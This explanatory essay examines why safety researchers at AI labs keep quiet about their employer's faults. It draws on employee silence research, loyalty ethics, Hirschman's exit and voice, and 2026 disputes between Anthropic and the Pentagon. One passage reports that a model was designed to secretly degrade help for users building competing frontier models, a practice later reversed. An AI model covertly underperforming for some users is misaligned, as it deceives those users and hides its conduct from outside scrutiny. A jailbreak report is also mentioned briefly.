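# Mission loyalty and reluctance to criticize an AI lab seen as the safer developer

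## What the reasoning is and which labs it has been applied to

Some people who work on AI safety inside an AI company believe their employer handles the risks of advanced AI better than its rivals do, so they keep quiet in public when they think it has done something wrong. In a hypothetical case, a researcher tests new models for dangerous abilities, and her company releases one before her team has finished a test she considered necessary. The announcement gives readers the impression that the testing was complete. She thinks this was wrong, but she also thinks two competitors would have skipped the test altogether. She drafts a post about it, thinks about who would share it and what they would use it for, then deletes the draft and writes to her manager instead.

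Nobody threatened her or told her to stay silent. Her reasons, laid out as an argument, go roughly like this ("lab" is the field's usual word for a company that builds advanced AI models):

1. This lab is safer than its rivals.
2. It matters which lab leads.
3. Public criticism from me would weaken the lab, arm its opponents or cost me influence inside it.
4. The good that my criticism would do is smaller than that harm.
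5. So I should keep quiet in public.

People who reason this way seldom publish the reasoning, because doing so would reveal that they have criticism to hold back. Parts of it do come out when people leave. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in October 2024, rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that for anyone who thinks Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good, "there is a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead." This argument moves from believing the lab is safer to wanting to protect its position. Zarkesh came to distrust where it led, and writes that the bar seemed high for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting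 as So8res (2026), attributes a similar pair of beliefs to the leaders of AI companies in general, and calls it an excuse to say that they cannot stop AI development but can race more safely than the competition.

The belief that a lab is safer only compares it with other labs, so the lab need not meet any minimum standard. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, says of Anthropic that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation demands. The researcher with the deleted draft can therefore think quite badly of her employer and still accept the whole argument, as long as she thinks worse of the other labs.

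The harm her post would do by weakening the lab is the product of how far it would set the lab back and how much worse things would go with a rival in front. If either is close to zero, so is the harm. Someone who thinks the labs are nearly alike would therefore expect little harm from even a very damaging post, and so would someone who thinks the rivals are reckless but doubts that a post could change who leads. She would weigh this harm against whatever the criticism might put right, which could be a single unfinished test or a habit of the whole company.

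The fear of arming opponents has some basis in what the company itself has said. In the filing for its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Lawyers write risk factors to cover things that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are, and it does not show that employees' criticism would make them likelier. But employees who read it learn that the company expects to have opponents.

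Critics may also lose influence within the lab, a concern that applies whether or not the lab is safer. A researcher at the most careless company in the industry could keep quiet to preserve their influence, provided that the company's choices matter and its leaders would stop listening to a public critic. People who defend holding back often mix this concern with the belief that the lab is safer, though either can apply without the other.

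### How a lab comes to be seen as the safer one

OpenAI started out with a reputation as the safer developer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) describes evidence from Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the two agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, and "There was no counterbalance." Altman had proposed the idea in an email to Musk that May, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its founding announcement described the need for a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest." The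 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, posted the announcement on its site.

OpenAI's lawyer gave the jury a less flattering account of Musk's role, saying that Musk had wanted to own more than half of a for-profit company and ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google. The two accounts differ on Musk's motives, but in both, beating Google was part of the plan from early on. So from the beginning, OpenAI's claim to be the responsible alternative was a reason for it to compete.

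Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became one of the main figures behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that the company has since pitched itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading labs. The split also had other causes. The Decoder, citing reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a long quarrel between Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman over control of the language model projects. It says Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined over recognition and access to important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. This doesn't disprove the safety motive, because people can leave a company over both its direction and how it treated them. The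 founders of a new company will naturally tell recruits more about the direction.

Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarizes the thesis on which Anthropic's founders built the company in two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs take part, so such labs have to stay at the frontier, among the developers of the most capable models. The second, which Amodei calls the "race to the top," is that competition on safety will lead rivals to improve their own safety practices.

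In theory, a frontier company that adopts a burdensome safety practice and stays competitive shows that the practice is workable, which puts pressure on rivals to match it. Once several companies have adopted the practice, governments can more easily make it compulsory. Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. Time's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile, reports Amodei's hope that the policy would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules, and adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since released similar policies. This order of events fits the theory but doesn't show that Anthropic's policy, which the company has since revised, caused the others. Similar policies may also differ in how tightly they bind a company.

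In October 2026 Amodei restated the theory in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an outside critic of the company. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them ..." On this theory, an employee who damages Anthropic's commercial position also damages the safety standards of the whole industry, because that position is what gives the company's example force. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later still came to regard pushing it forward as desirable.

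In that reply, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day, and he conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. But he was answering someone whose job is to scrutinize AI companies. An employee could agree with everything he wrote and still conclude that the scrutiny should come from people like Calvin rather than from employees.

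A founding story and a theory probably would not sustain the belief for long without conduct to support it. Amodei's reply lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic commercially, including its part in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and its strict safeguards against helping anyone make biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions came at substantial cost but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. *Anthropic files for IPO*, in Tom's Hardware, recounts that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove guardrails from its models, as the Trump administration wanted. Employees can cite such episodes, which sceptics have to explain, as evidence for the belief.

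Personal trust also matters. In 2022, Ivan Vendrov was choosing between Anthropic and a short contract with OpenAI's governance team. He told one of Anthropic's co-founders that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly, and that they trusted him. Vendrov writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that, in retrospect, this was when he decided to join. He reconstructed the conversation from memory and warns readers not to treat his few months in a junior role as a portrait of the company. By his account, though, he was persuaded by a claim he had no way to check. Employees keep hearing the company's message after they join. Amodei leads them through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, according to a Washington Post report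 excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The label of "safer lab" has moved at least once, from OpenAI to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, and outsiders dispute it for both companies. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded from Altman's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit that no head of an AI company can easily present himself as more ethical than the rest. A researcher who held back criticism of OpenAI in 2018 because it seemed the responsible alternative to Google, and who then followed the Amodeis to Anthropic, would by 2021 have had the same reason to protect OpenAI's competitor. People who follow this reasoning protect whichever lab they currently believe to be safer, and the reasoning doesn't help them notice when that belief is out of date.

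### Criticism, warnings and internal objections

Warning about AI in general is different from criticizing one's own employer, so people at AI companies can talk about danger in public all the time and still stay silent about their employer's faults. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company can publish that sentence about itself because it isn't admitting to misconduct. Some sceptics even see such warnings as advertising meant to make the products seem all-powerful.

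Public criticism here means a statement that outsiders can read and that faults something the speaker's own company did or failed to do. An employee who says "We released this model before we had finished testing it" is criticizing the company, rather than giving a general warning such as "Advanced AI could kill people." The complaint that all the labs are racing falls between the two, because it faults the speaker's employer only as one of many. Naming the company removes most of the doubt, as when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives."

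An internal objection may have the same content as public criticism but a different audience. The researcher who wrote to her manager did object, perhaps fiercely and to her own detriment, and she may have got the test finished. People outside the company would not know about her objection, whether or not it succeeded.

### Prosocial silence

Organizational researchers call what she did in public prosocial silence, which means withholding information or opinions to benefit other people or the organization. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, argued that silence at work is more than the absence of speech, and distinguished this type from two others by motive. Employees show acquiescent silence when they are resigned and expect that speaking will change nothing, and defensive silence when they fear what speaking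 will bring. A questionnaire built on these types asks people to rate statements from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very often), and *Exploring the Impact of Authentic Leadership on Nurses' Organisational Citizenship Behaviour* gives an example for each. The acquiescent example is "I passively keep ideas about solutions to problems to myself," and the defensive one is "I do not speak up and suggest ideas for change, based on fear." The prosocial example, "I refuse to divulge information that might harm the organization," describes the deleted draft almost exactly.

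The fit is imperfect in two ways. First, *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) defines employee silence as withholding concerns from someone who could effect change, which in most workplaces means a boss. The AI researcher told her boss but withheld her concern from regulators, journalists, customers and the public, who might also have effected change but are outside the organization. Second, she may care little for the company itself and be attached to it because of the good it is meant to do, which is called mission loyalty. She believes her silence helps the world by helping the company.

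"Prosocial" describes what the silent person intends, whether the result is good or bad. The motive can also be mixed. Knoll and colleagues, who surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries, note that prosocial silence usually goes with positive feelings but can exist alongside shame, sadness and fear. They also measured a selfish motive for silence, such as protecting a knowledge advantage or avoiding extra work.

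Several other things keep AI company staff quiet, and from outside they look the same. Some staff are constrained by contracts. Vendrov chose which memories to publish partly to respect the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed, and some employees elsewhere have signed non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to speak ill of a company. Equity can also keep staff quiet. Tom's Hardware observed in June 2026 that the planned share offerings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could make many employees very wealthy, and by late November Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic as a trillion-dollar public company. Even an employee who has pledged to give most of the shares away, as an Anthropic recruiter invited Vendrov to do, has a reason to want them to hold their value. Others fear for their careers or expect colleagues to call them troublemakers,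 and plenty of staff presumably say nothing critical because they agree with what the company is doing. Van Dyne and colleagues proposed that observers misjudge the motives for silence more often than the motives for speech, because speech gives them words to interpret. This was a theoretical proposition when they published it, but it seems to apply here, since a reader who comes across no post has nothing to examine. Researchers can use questionnaires to ask silent people about their motives, but the answers are reliable only if people know their own reasons. The researcher with the deleted draft might own shares, worry about her next job and believe in the mission, and not know which of these decided the matter.

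## The case for holding back in public

The researcher may have had mixed motives for not posting, but her argument depends on the harm she expected a post to do. She thought the lab might lose ground to competitors, its opponents might use her words, and her colleagues might stop listening to her. People in and around AI companies have defended each of these worries, and the US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gave its staff new reasons for the first two.

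### What the safer lab loses, its rivals can gain

Labs compete for researchers, customers and the trust of officials. A researcher who turns down one lab because of criticism she has read will often join another, and a business that needs a frontier model will buy from another lab if it rejects the first. So even true criticism of the safer lab can make things worse if it leads readers to choose developers that behave worse but whose staff have criticized them less in public.

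In a 2025 forum discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities gave a general version of this reasoning. The employee thought the work was probably good on balance because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but counted the push it gave to AI development as a downside. The employee would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way, but saw no sign that they did. Despite wanting Anthropic to gain influence, the employee was blunt about the industry, and in the same comment called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and said a global moratorium of a few decades would be a big improvement.

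Public criticism from an insider could probably do the most damage to recruitment. In June 2026, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* attributed part of the company's strength to offering researchers the chance to build enormously powerful AI with "the mantle of being the sort of person who cares about the dangers." OpenAI, by contrast, had dealt with its internal conflicts by losing a lot of talent, much of it to Anthropic. The article describes the fit between Anthropic's ideals and its business as both effective and alarming. If the analysis is right, many good researchers work at Anthropic because they believe it is the safer lab, and a current employee who said otherwise could shake that belief more than an outside critic. The same criticism would deter fewer candidates if it came from an employee of a lab that people don't join for its ethics.

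Anthropic's break with the Pentagon shows how a lab can lose customers and official trust. The US military had been using Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and on February 26 Amodei refused in a public statement. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated it a supply chain risk, using powers that Congress had created to counter sabotage by adversaries.

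Some of the business Anthropic lost went to competitors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic with questions and doubts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

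Someone who thinks Anthropic is the safer lab would see this as business and official trust moving to less scrupulous developers. But the customers who left were reacting to a government ban, a far stronger force than an employee's post. So although the episode is good evidence of where lost business goes, it barely supports the claim that criticism by staff would cause such losses. The argument is also weaker for talent than for customers, because a researcher put off by Anthropic could go to a university, a government institute or an outside group that tests models, and no rival lab would gain.

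### Opponents can use an insider's words

People who post in public cannot choose their readers. The researcher with the deleted draft was writing for people who want labs to finish their tests. The post could also have reached a rival's sales team, a lobbyist arguing that safety rules are for show, or an official looking for grounds to act against the company. Any of them could have quoted one sentence and left out the part about competitors being worse.

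The Pentagon dispute shows how closely officials will read what a company's people say. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, argued for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press," and he distrusted it partly because of "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO and others associated with the company." Staff could reasonably take the last phrase to include them. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

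The government also used a memo that Amodei had written only for employees as evidence against the company. In the memo, sent on February 27, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater." It leaked, The Information published it, and Michael cited the article in a court declaration later in March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that officials had known of the memo when they made the designation, so the memo cannot have caused that decision. The episode strengthens the fear of hostile readers, but it also weakens the usual remedy of objecting only on internal channels, because those objections may also leak to the press.

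Courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic's words brought on the punishment. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public. She noted that the private negotiations had stayed respectful and that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted "based on the company's refusal to assent to a contract term" and not on the company's support for AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals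 court would probably take the case.

If Judge Lin is right, public statements brought on a punishment that a quiet refusal might have avoided. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic would have faced the same exclusion even if it had said nothing in public. In both accounts, Anthropic's leaders had criticized the government. No employee had criticized Anthropic itself, so the case doesn't directly show what would happen to a lab whose staff did.

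It does give them grounds for worry, though. Officials were trying to show that nobody could trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, and Judge Lin called their record "slim." If one of the company's safety staff had said that it released a model before finishing the tests, that would probably have helped the officials more than most of the evidence they had. A group of 38 employees from major AI companies told the court that the government's measures threatened to chill "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology. They supported Anthropic's side, so they had reason to stress the effect, but they were also describing their own profession.

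Judges and employees may also disagree about how much is at stake. At an earlier stage of the case, the appeals court weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An employee who thinks Anthropic's place at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely would also count the increased risk of catastrophe as part of the harm, which no court will do.

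A second conflict began with a report of a weakness in one of Anthropic's products. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the order gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak," a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and wrote that it had turned up a small number of minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Stratechery, the report apparently came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

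Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored global access after the government relaxed the controls. The damage lasted a little over two weeks. Safety researchers routinely find and discuss such weaknesses. If Anthropic's description is accurate, one narrow weakness was enough to take the company's best models off the market, and an employee about to post that a safeguard was weaker than advertised might well have reconsidered. But her silence would not have prevented the June order, because the information came from outside the company.

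Defenders of restraint also complain that a lab which discloses more gets criticized more. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card disclosed that Anthropic would make the model less effective for people trying to build competing frontier models, without telling them. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Stratechery responded that Anthropic had "willfully validated some of its critics' worst fears" about being a supply chain risk, because it had shown itself willing to alter its models in secret to serve its policy preferences. Anthropic then changed the practice so that the model openly hands such requests to an older one. A company that did the same thing without disclosing it would have escaped the criticism, but it would also have gone on doing it, so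 the episode shows employees both the risk of disclosure and the good it can do.

Critics may also focus on the safer lab because they have some hope of changing it. Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic* (2024) is a long list of requests to the company, from letting outside auditors test its models to releasing everyone from non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that he thought Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety and that he chose it because it was the most likely to listen. A list for any other lab would have included most of the same items "plus lots more." A reader who judged the labs by the number of published complaints would therefore reverse his ranking.

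Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic, among other things, to encourage staff to talk about their views with outsiders. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works there, replied that he did feel welcome to do so, but had to avoid misleading anyone while also keeping the company's secrets. He therefore routinely showed his comments to several colleagues and often redrafted them. He guessed that most of his colleagues seldom wrote in public because it was "absolutely exhausting." Readers treat a slip of memory as a lie, he wrote, and "it'll be taken out of context either way." He was referring to readers who worry about AI safety themselves, and he called a loud minority of them the most hostile and least charitable people he dealt with.

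Another commenter thought speaking for Anthropic was stressful mainly because its plan made so little sense that it was hard to defend. Hatfield-Dodds said this read more like an insult than a considered explanation. Both could be partly right. A weak plan is hard to defend, but confidentiality can make a good one hard to defend too, since the speaker may not be free to give the facts that would settle the point. Hatfield-Dodds's account is first-hand evidence of why staff find public writing unpleasant, but much weaker evidence that their writing hurts the company.

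Confidentiality can also make an insider's criticism easier to dismiss. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the accompanying newspaper story contained only one specific complaint, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer sympathized with the signatories but expected the letter to give sceptics "more ammunition" for saying that people who fear AI never produce evidence. The researcher with the unfinished test faces the same difficulty, because her post will look thin unless she includes details that her agreement forbids her to share.

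### A public critic may lose her hearing inside

In September 2025 a forum post urged safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should stop. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied with perhaps the fullest defence of restraint anyone at a lab has given in public. He disagreed with the post's main premise because he thought a ban was politically unachievable and other policies were more likely to be worth pushing for. But he added that he would not make such statements even if he agreed with them. He reasoned that a statement would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or be noticed by people including colleagues annoyed that it might cause trouble for the lab, which would reduce his ability to change things there.

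He worried that senior people would come to see safety researchers in general as radicals and troublemakers. He thought this had probably happened to some extent already, after several waves of safety staff had left OpenAI and its board had tried to remove Altman. On this view, a public critic reduces her colleagues' influence as well as her own, without their agreement. He was not especially afraid that anyone would be fired, because a company that fired a researcher for speaking up would risk making them a martyr.

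He also said that managers at a large company let people talk to journalists or go on podcasts if they trust them to avoid alarming headlines, and that communications staff often want the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. Someone who causes a problem can expect to lose that permission, so he chose to cooperate, saying only true things and avoiding subjects on which he could say nothing useful. He conceded that listeners who thought he was speaking his whole mind might draw the wrong conclusions. He was sorry about that but thought cooperating was still worthwhile.

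He thought safety researchers could persuade people better inside the company. Most of them have no public profile, and their colleagues who build the models don't follow what they post. A frank comment in a company-wide chat channel, or a memo with striking examples of current AI systems misbehaving, would reach those colleagues with less risk. He also pointed out that the staff who worry about publicity are not the engineers and executives whose decisions affect safety, so a company that is timid about the press might still listen to its researchers about how to train a model.

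The DeepMind researcher was discussing statements about the whole industry. Criticizing one's own employer would presumably annoy colleagues more, so if he is right, his argument should apply even more strongly to the researcher's draft. But he based it on his own experience at one company and his general picture of how large organizations behave, and other lab staff in the discussion had a different impression. An OpenAI employee who opposed a ban still supported a colleague's right to argue for one and wanted labs to have a culture in which people felt free to do so. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium reported regularly saying such things at work without much social penalty, but did not expect the same at other labs. If staff at the safer lab face less social penalty for speaking, they have less reason than staff elsewhere to hold back on these grounds.

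Platformer described a gloomier pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. Companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards and listen to them for a while. Executives then lose interest and cut the team's funding, some members speak out, and the company breaks up what is left of the team. In this account, the team has already lost its influence by the time anyone speaks out, so public criticism may be more a sign of that loss than its cause. That would make the pattern a weaker warning to potential public critics than it first appears.

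Another AI safety researcher went further in a forum comment, writing that it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's leaders were under little pressure from their staff. He thought people in AI safety often hold strong and rather arbitrary opinions about what would be terrible for a lab to do. His example was the decision to push forward the capabilities frontier. He thought the decision was probably right and the world would probably be worse off if employees had resisted it harder. He still faulted how the company had handled it, and thought its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own actions.

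This argument applies to pressure of any kind, including the memo to a manager. The researcher with the deleted draft may not have considered that her objection could be mistaken and that the lab could have done worse by listening to her. But the argument depends on trusting the leaders' judgment over that of their staff, and the same comment gives a reason not to.

### Hirschman on leaving, objecting and loyalty

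People can use their influence inside a company only while they stay there. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what people do when a firm or other organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or try to change it ("voice"). Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service even though shippers could use trucks. The most demanding customers had switched to trucks, and managers who could count on public money did not much mind losing them.

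A lab could get worse if its most safety-minded employees resigned at their first serious disappointment, because the staff who remained would be those who minded less. Hirschman thought loyalty could prevent this, since a loyal member puts off leaving and meanwhile has more reason to work for change. But managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave than to someone who never will, so loyalty does the most good when it delays a resignation without ruling it out. An employee who would stay at Anthropic whatever it did, because she thought every other lab was worse, would lose the influence that comes from being willing to leave.

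Hirschman also considered organizations whose harmful effects reach people who have left. An AI researcher who resigns, for example, still lives in a world affected by her old lab's models. A researcher may therefore feel obliged to stay to prevent the worst, and Hirschman noticed that this feeling can grow stronger as the organization deteriorates. James Thomson, writing about American officials during the Vietnam War, described a related habit, the effectiveness trap, in which people stay silent now to keep their influence for a later fight.

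His theory supports staying and objecting, but it gives no special support to staying quiet in public, because he counted appeals to public opinion as voice, along with complaints to managers. Anyone using his work to defend restraint has to add the DeepMind researcher's claim that people inside a lab stop listening to a critic who goes public. A critic may also want to save her credibility for the most serious cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a similar point about rationing warnings.

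### Putting numbers on the choice

A person who accepts all three arguments could still decide to speak, if the fault was serious enough and likely enough to be put right. The comparison is easier to follow as a formula. Speaking is worth it if

**chance of a fix × value of the fix > loss of lead × safety edge + value of influence lost**

The value of the fix is how much it would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The loss of lead is the drop in the lab's chance of ending up ahead of its rivals. The safety edge is how much lower the risk of catastrophe would be with this lab in front rather than a rival. All three are in percentage points. Nobody has measured them, so the numbers that follow are invented to show how the comparison works.

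Suppose a public post has a 1% chance of getting a fault corrected, and the correction would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 points. The expected gain is 1% of 0.5, or 0.005 points. Suppose also that the safety edge is 2 points, ignoring influence for now. If the post lowers the lab's chance of leading by 0.1 points, the expected loss is 0.1% of 2, or 0.002 points, so posting is better. If it lowers that chance by 0.5 points, the expected loss is 0.01 points, so staying silent is better. The gain and loss are equal if the post lowers the lab's chance of leading by 0.25 points.

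The break-even point moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Assumption changed | Expected gain from speaking | Loss of lead at which the two sides balance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 points | 0.25 points |
| Chance of a fix is 5% | 0.025 points | 1.25 points |
| Safety edge is 0.5 points | 0.005 points | 1 point |
| Safety edge is 10 points | 0.005 points | 0.05 points |
| Influence worth 0.003 points is lost | 0.005 points | 0.1 points |

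Someone who believes her lab is vastly safer than its rivals should therefore be deterred by even a tiny risk to its lead. With a safety edge of 10 points, a post that lowered the lab's chance of leading by one in two thousand would cancel out the gain from posting. A strong belief in the lab thus has a large effect on the calculation, and is dangerous if it is wrong. How far anyone should trust that number depends on whether staff can tell that their lab is safer, and by how much.

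How much of its lead a lab would lose depends on whether public criticism actually hurts it or helps its opponents. People may overestimate this loss because a hostile headline is easier to imagine than a customer who ignores it.

The chance of a fix should be only the chance that speaking in public adds to a private objection. If writing to her manager gives the researcher a 0.6% chance of getting the fault corrected, and a post would raise this to 1%, the post adds only 0.4 percentage points. The expected gain falls to 0.002 points, and speaking breaks even if it reduces the lead by only 0.1 points. If the manager is certain to ignore her, she can count the full 1%. So the case for restraint is strongest where internal objections get results, which is also where influence is worth the most.

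The value of the fix can be negative if the critic is wrong about the fault, as the comment about Anthropic's leaders suggests she sometimes will be. The formula also counts only the benefit of correcting this one fault. Even if a post changed nothing at the lab, regulators, customers and people considering a job there could learn something from it that they couldn't find out otherwise. Its value to them depends on how much outsiders can learn when insiders hold back.

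## The case for criticizing the lab in public

If lab staff decide whether to speak out by weighing the chance of a fix against the loss of the lab's lead, silence is acceptable whenever it produces the better outcome. People who want staff to speak out often dispute the numbers, but they also think the calculation omits what staff owe to others. They think the researcher who deleted her draft could be right that she works for the safest lab and still owe the public an account of the unfinished test.

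### What people exposed to the risk are owed

Anthropic warned investors of existential risks to humanity, but most of the people who would bear those risks own no shares, have never used Claude, and can't escape the danger by declining to buy anything. John Kleinig's entry *Loyalty* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases the case for whistleblowing on the observations that organizations often don't deal with their own failures and that those failures often endanger outsiders. Outsiders therefore have a "prima facie right to know" about the harms they face, a right that holds unless something weightier overrides it.

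People have a right to know about the risks an AI lab exposes them to, even if those risks are smaller than the ones its rivals pose. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon has the lowest death rate in the city should still be told about a mistake in his own operation.

Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes a related view, that whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. If so, the researcher's post could be worth publishing even if her lab never finished the test, because readers could consider the omission when deciding whether to use the model, apply to the company or support a law.

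A defender of restraint might object that some readers will use the information badly, for instance by switching to a more careless lab, and some might. But a researcher who withholds it for that reason is deciding what everyone else can be trusted to know, while being paid by the company it would embarrass.

A harder objection to answer is that a right to know doesn't settle who should be told, or who should tell them. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard against biological weapons would endanger the people it informed, so that kind of knowledge should go to a regulator or an auditor. The company and its board also have a duty to disclose before any one employee does. The duty becomes hers when the others who know have decided to say nothing. That may well be her situation, since only her team and a few managers know how far the test got.

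### Loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the company

Kleinig defines loyalty as a disposition to stick with an association that one values for its own sake, even when this requires sacrifice. He thinks people are loyal mainly to other people and to groups. The American philosopher Josiah Royce instead defined loyalty as devotion to a cause, but philosophers who share Kleinig's view reply that there are already words for that, such as commitment and integrity.

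Mission loyalty is only partly loyalty by Kleinig's definition. The researcher is committed to a goal and believes the company serves it. If she stopped believing that, her commitment would give her no reason to protect the company.

Attachments can change, however. Kleinig observes that people often come to value an association for its own sake, whatever drew them to it, and then feel pride or shame at what it does. Someone who joined a lab to reduce the risk from AI and spent three years there among friends may have become loyal to the company while still describing herself as loyal to the mission. She would then remain reluctant to criticize the company even if it stopped doing good.

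Someone can also be loyal to the company and criticize it. Kleinig uses the idea of a loyal opposition, whose members try to correct an organization within limits compatible with its well-being. Cooke writes in *Whistle Blowing* that whistleblowers typically appeal to the organization's stated values. The deleted draft did this by holding the lab to its own standard of testing. If she published it, she could fairly say that she wanted the company to be what it claimed to be.

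That would answer a charge of bad faith, but the post could still do damage. Kleinig accepts that whistleblowing can cripple an organization with costs and restrictions and hurt innocent people who work there. A defender of restraint would say that this risk of harm puts public criticism of the safer lab outside the limits of loyal opposition.

The business ethicist Ronald Duska went further and argued that employees have no duty of loyalty to a company at all, not even one that other duties could outweigh. As Corvino (2002) sets out the argument in *Loyalty in business?*, loyalty belongs only in relationships that call on people to sacrifice themselves and expect nothing in return, and working for a company doesn't call for this.

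Corvino replied that Duska's phrase about self-sacrifice can be read narrowly or broadly, and that one of the premises fails either way. Read narrowly, the phrase excludes some relationships in which loyalty is appropriate, probably including many friendships, since friends do expect something back over the years. Read broadly enough to include those friendships, it also includes many jobs, which makes the second premise false. Corvino still agreed with Duska that loyalty doesn't conflict with the duty to blow the whistle. The philosopher Robert Larmer had also argued, in 1992, that the two are entirely compatible.

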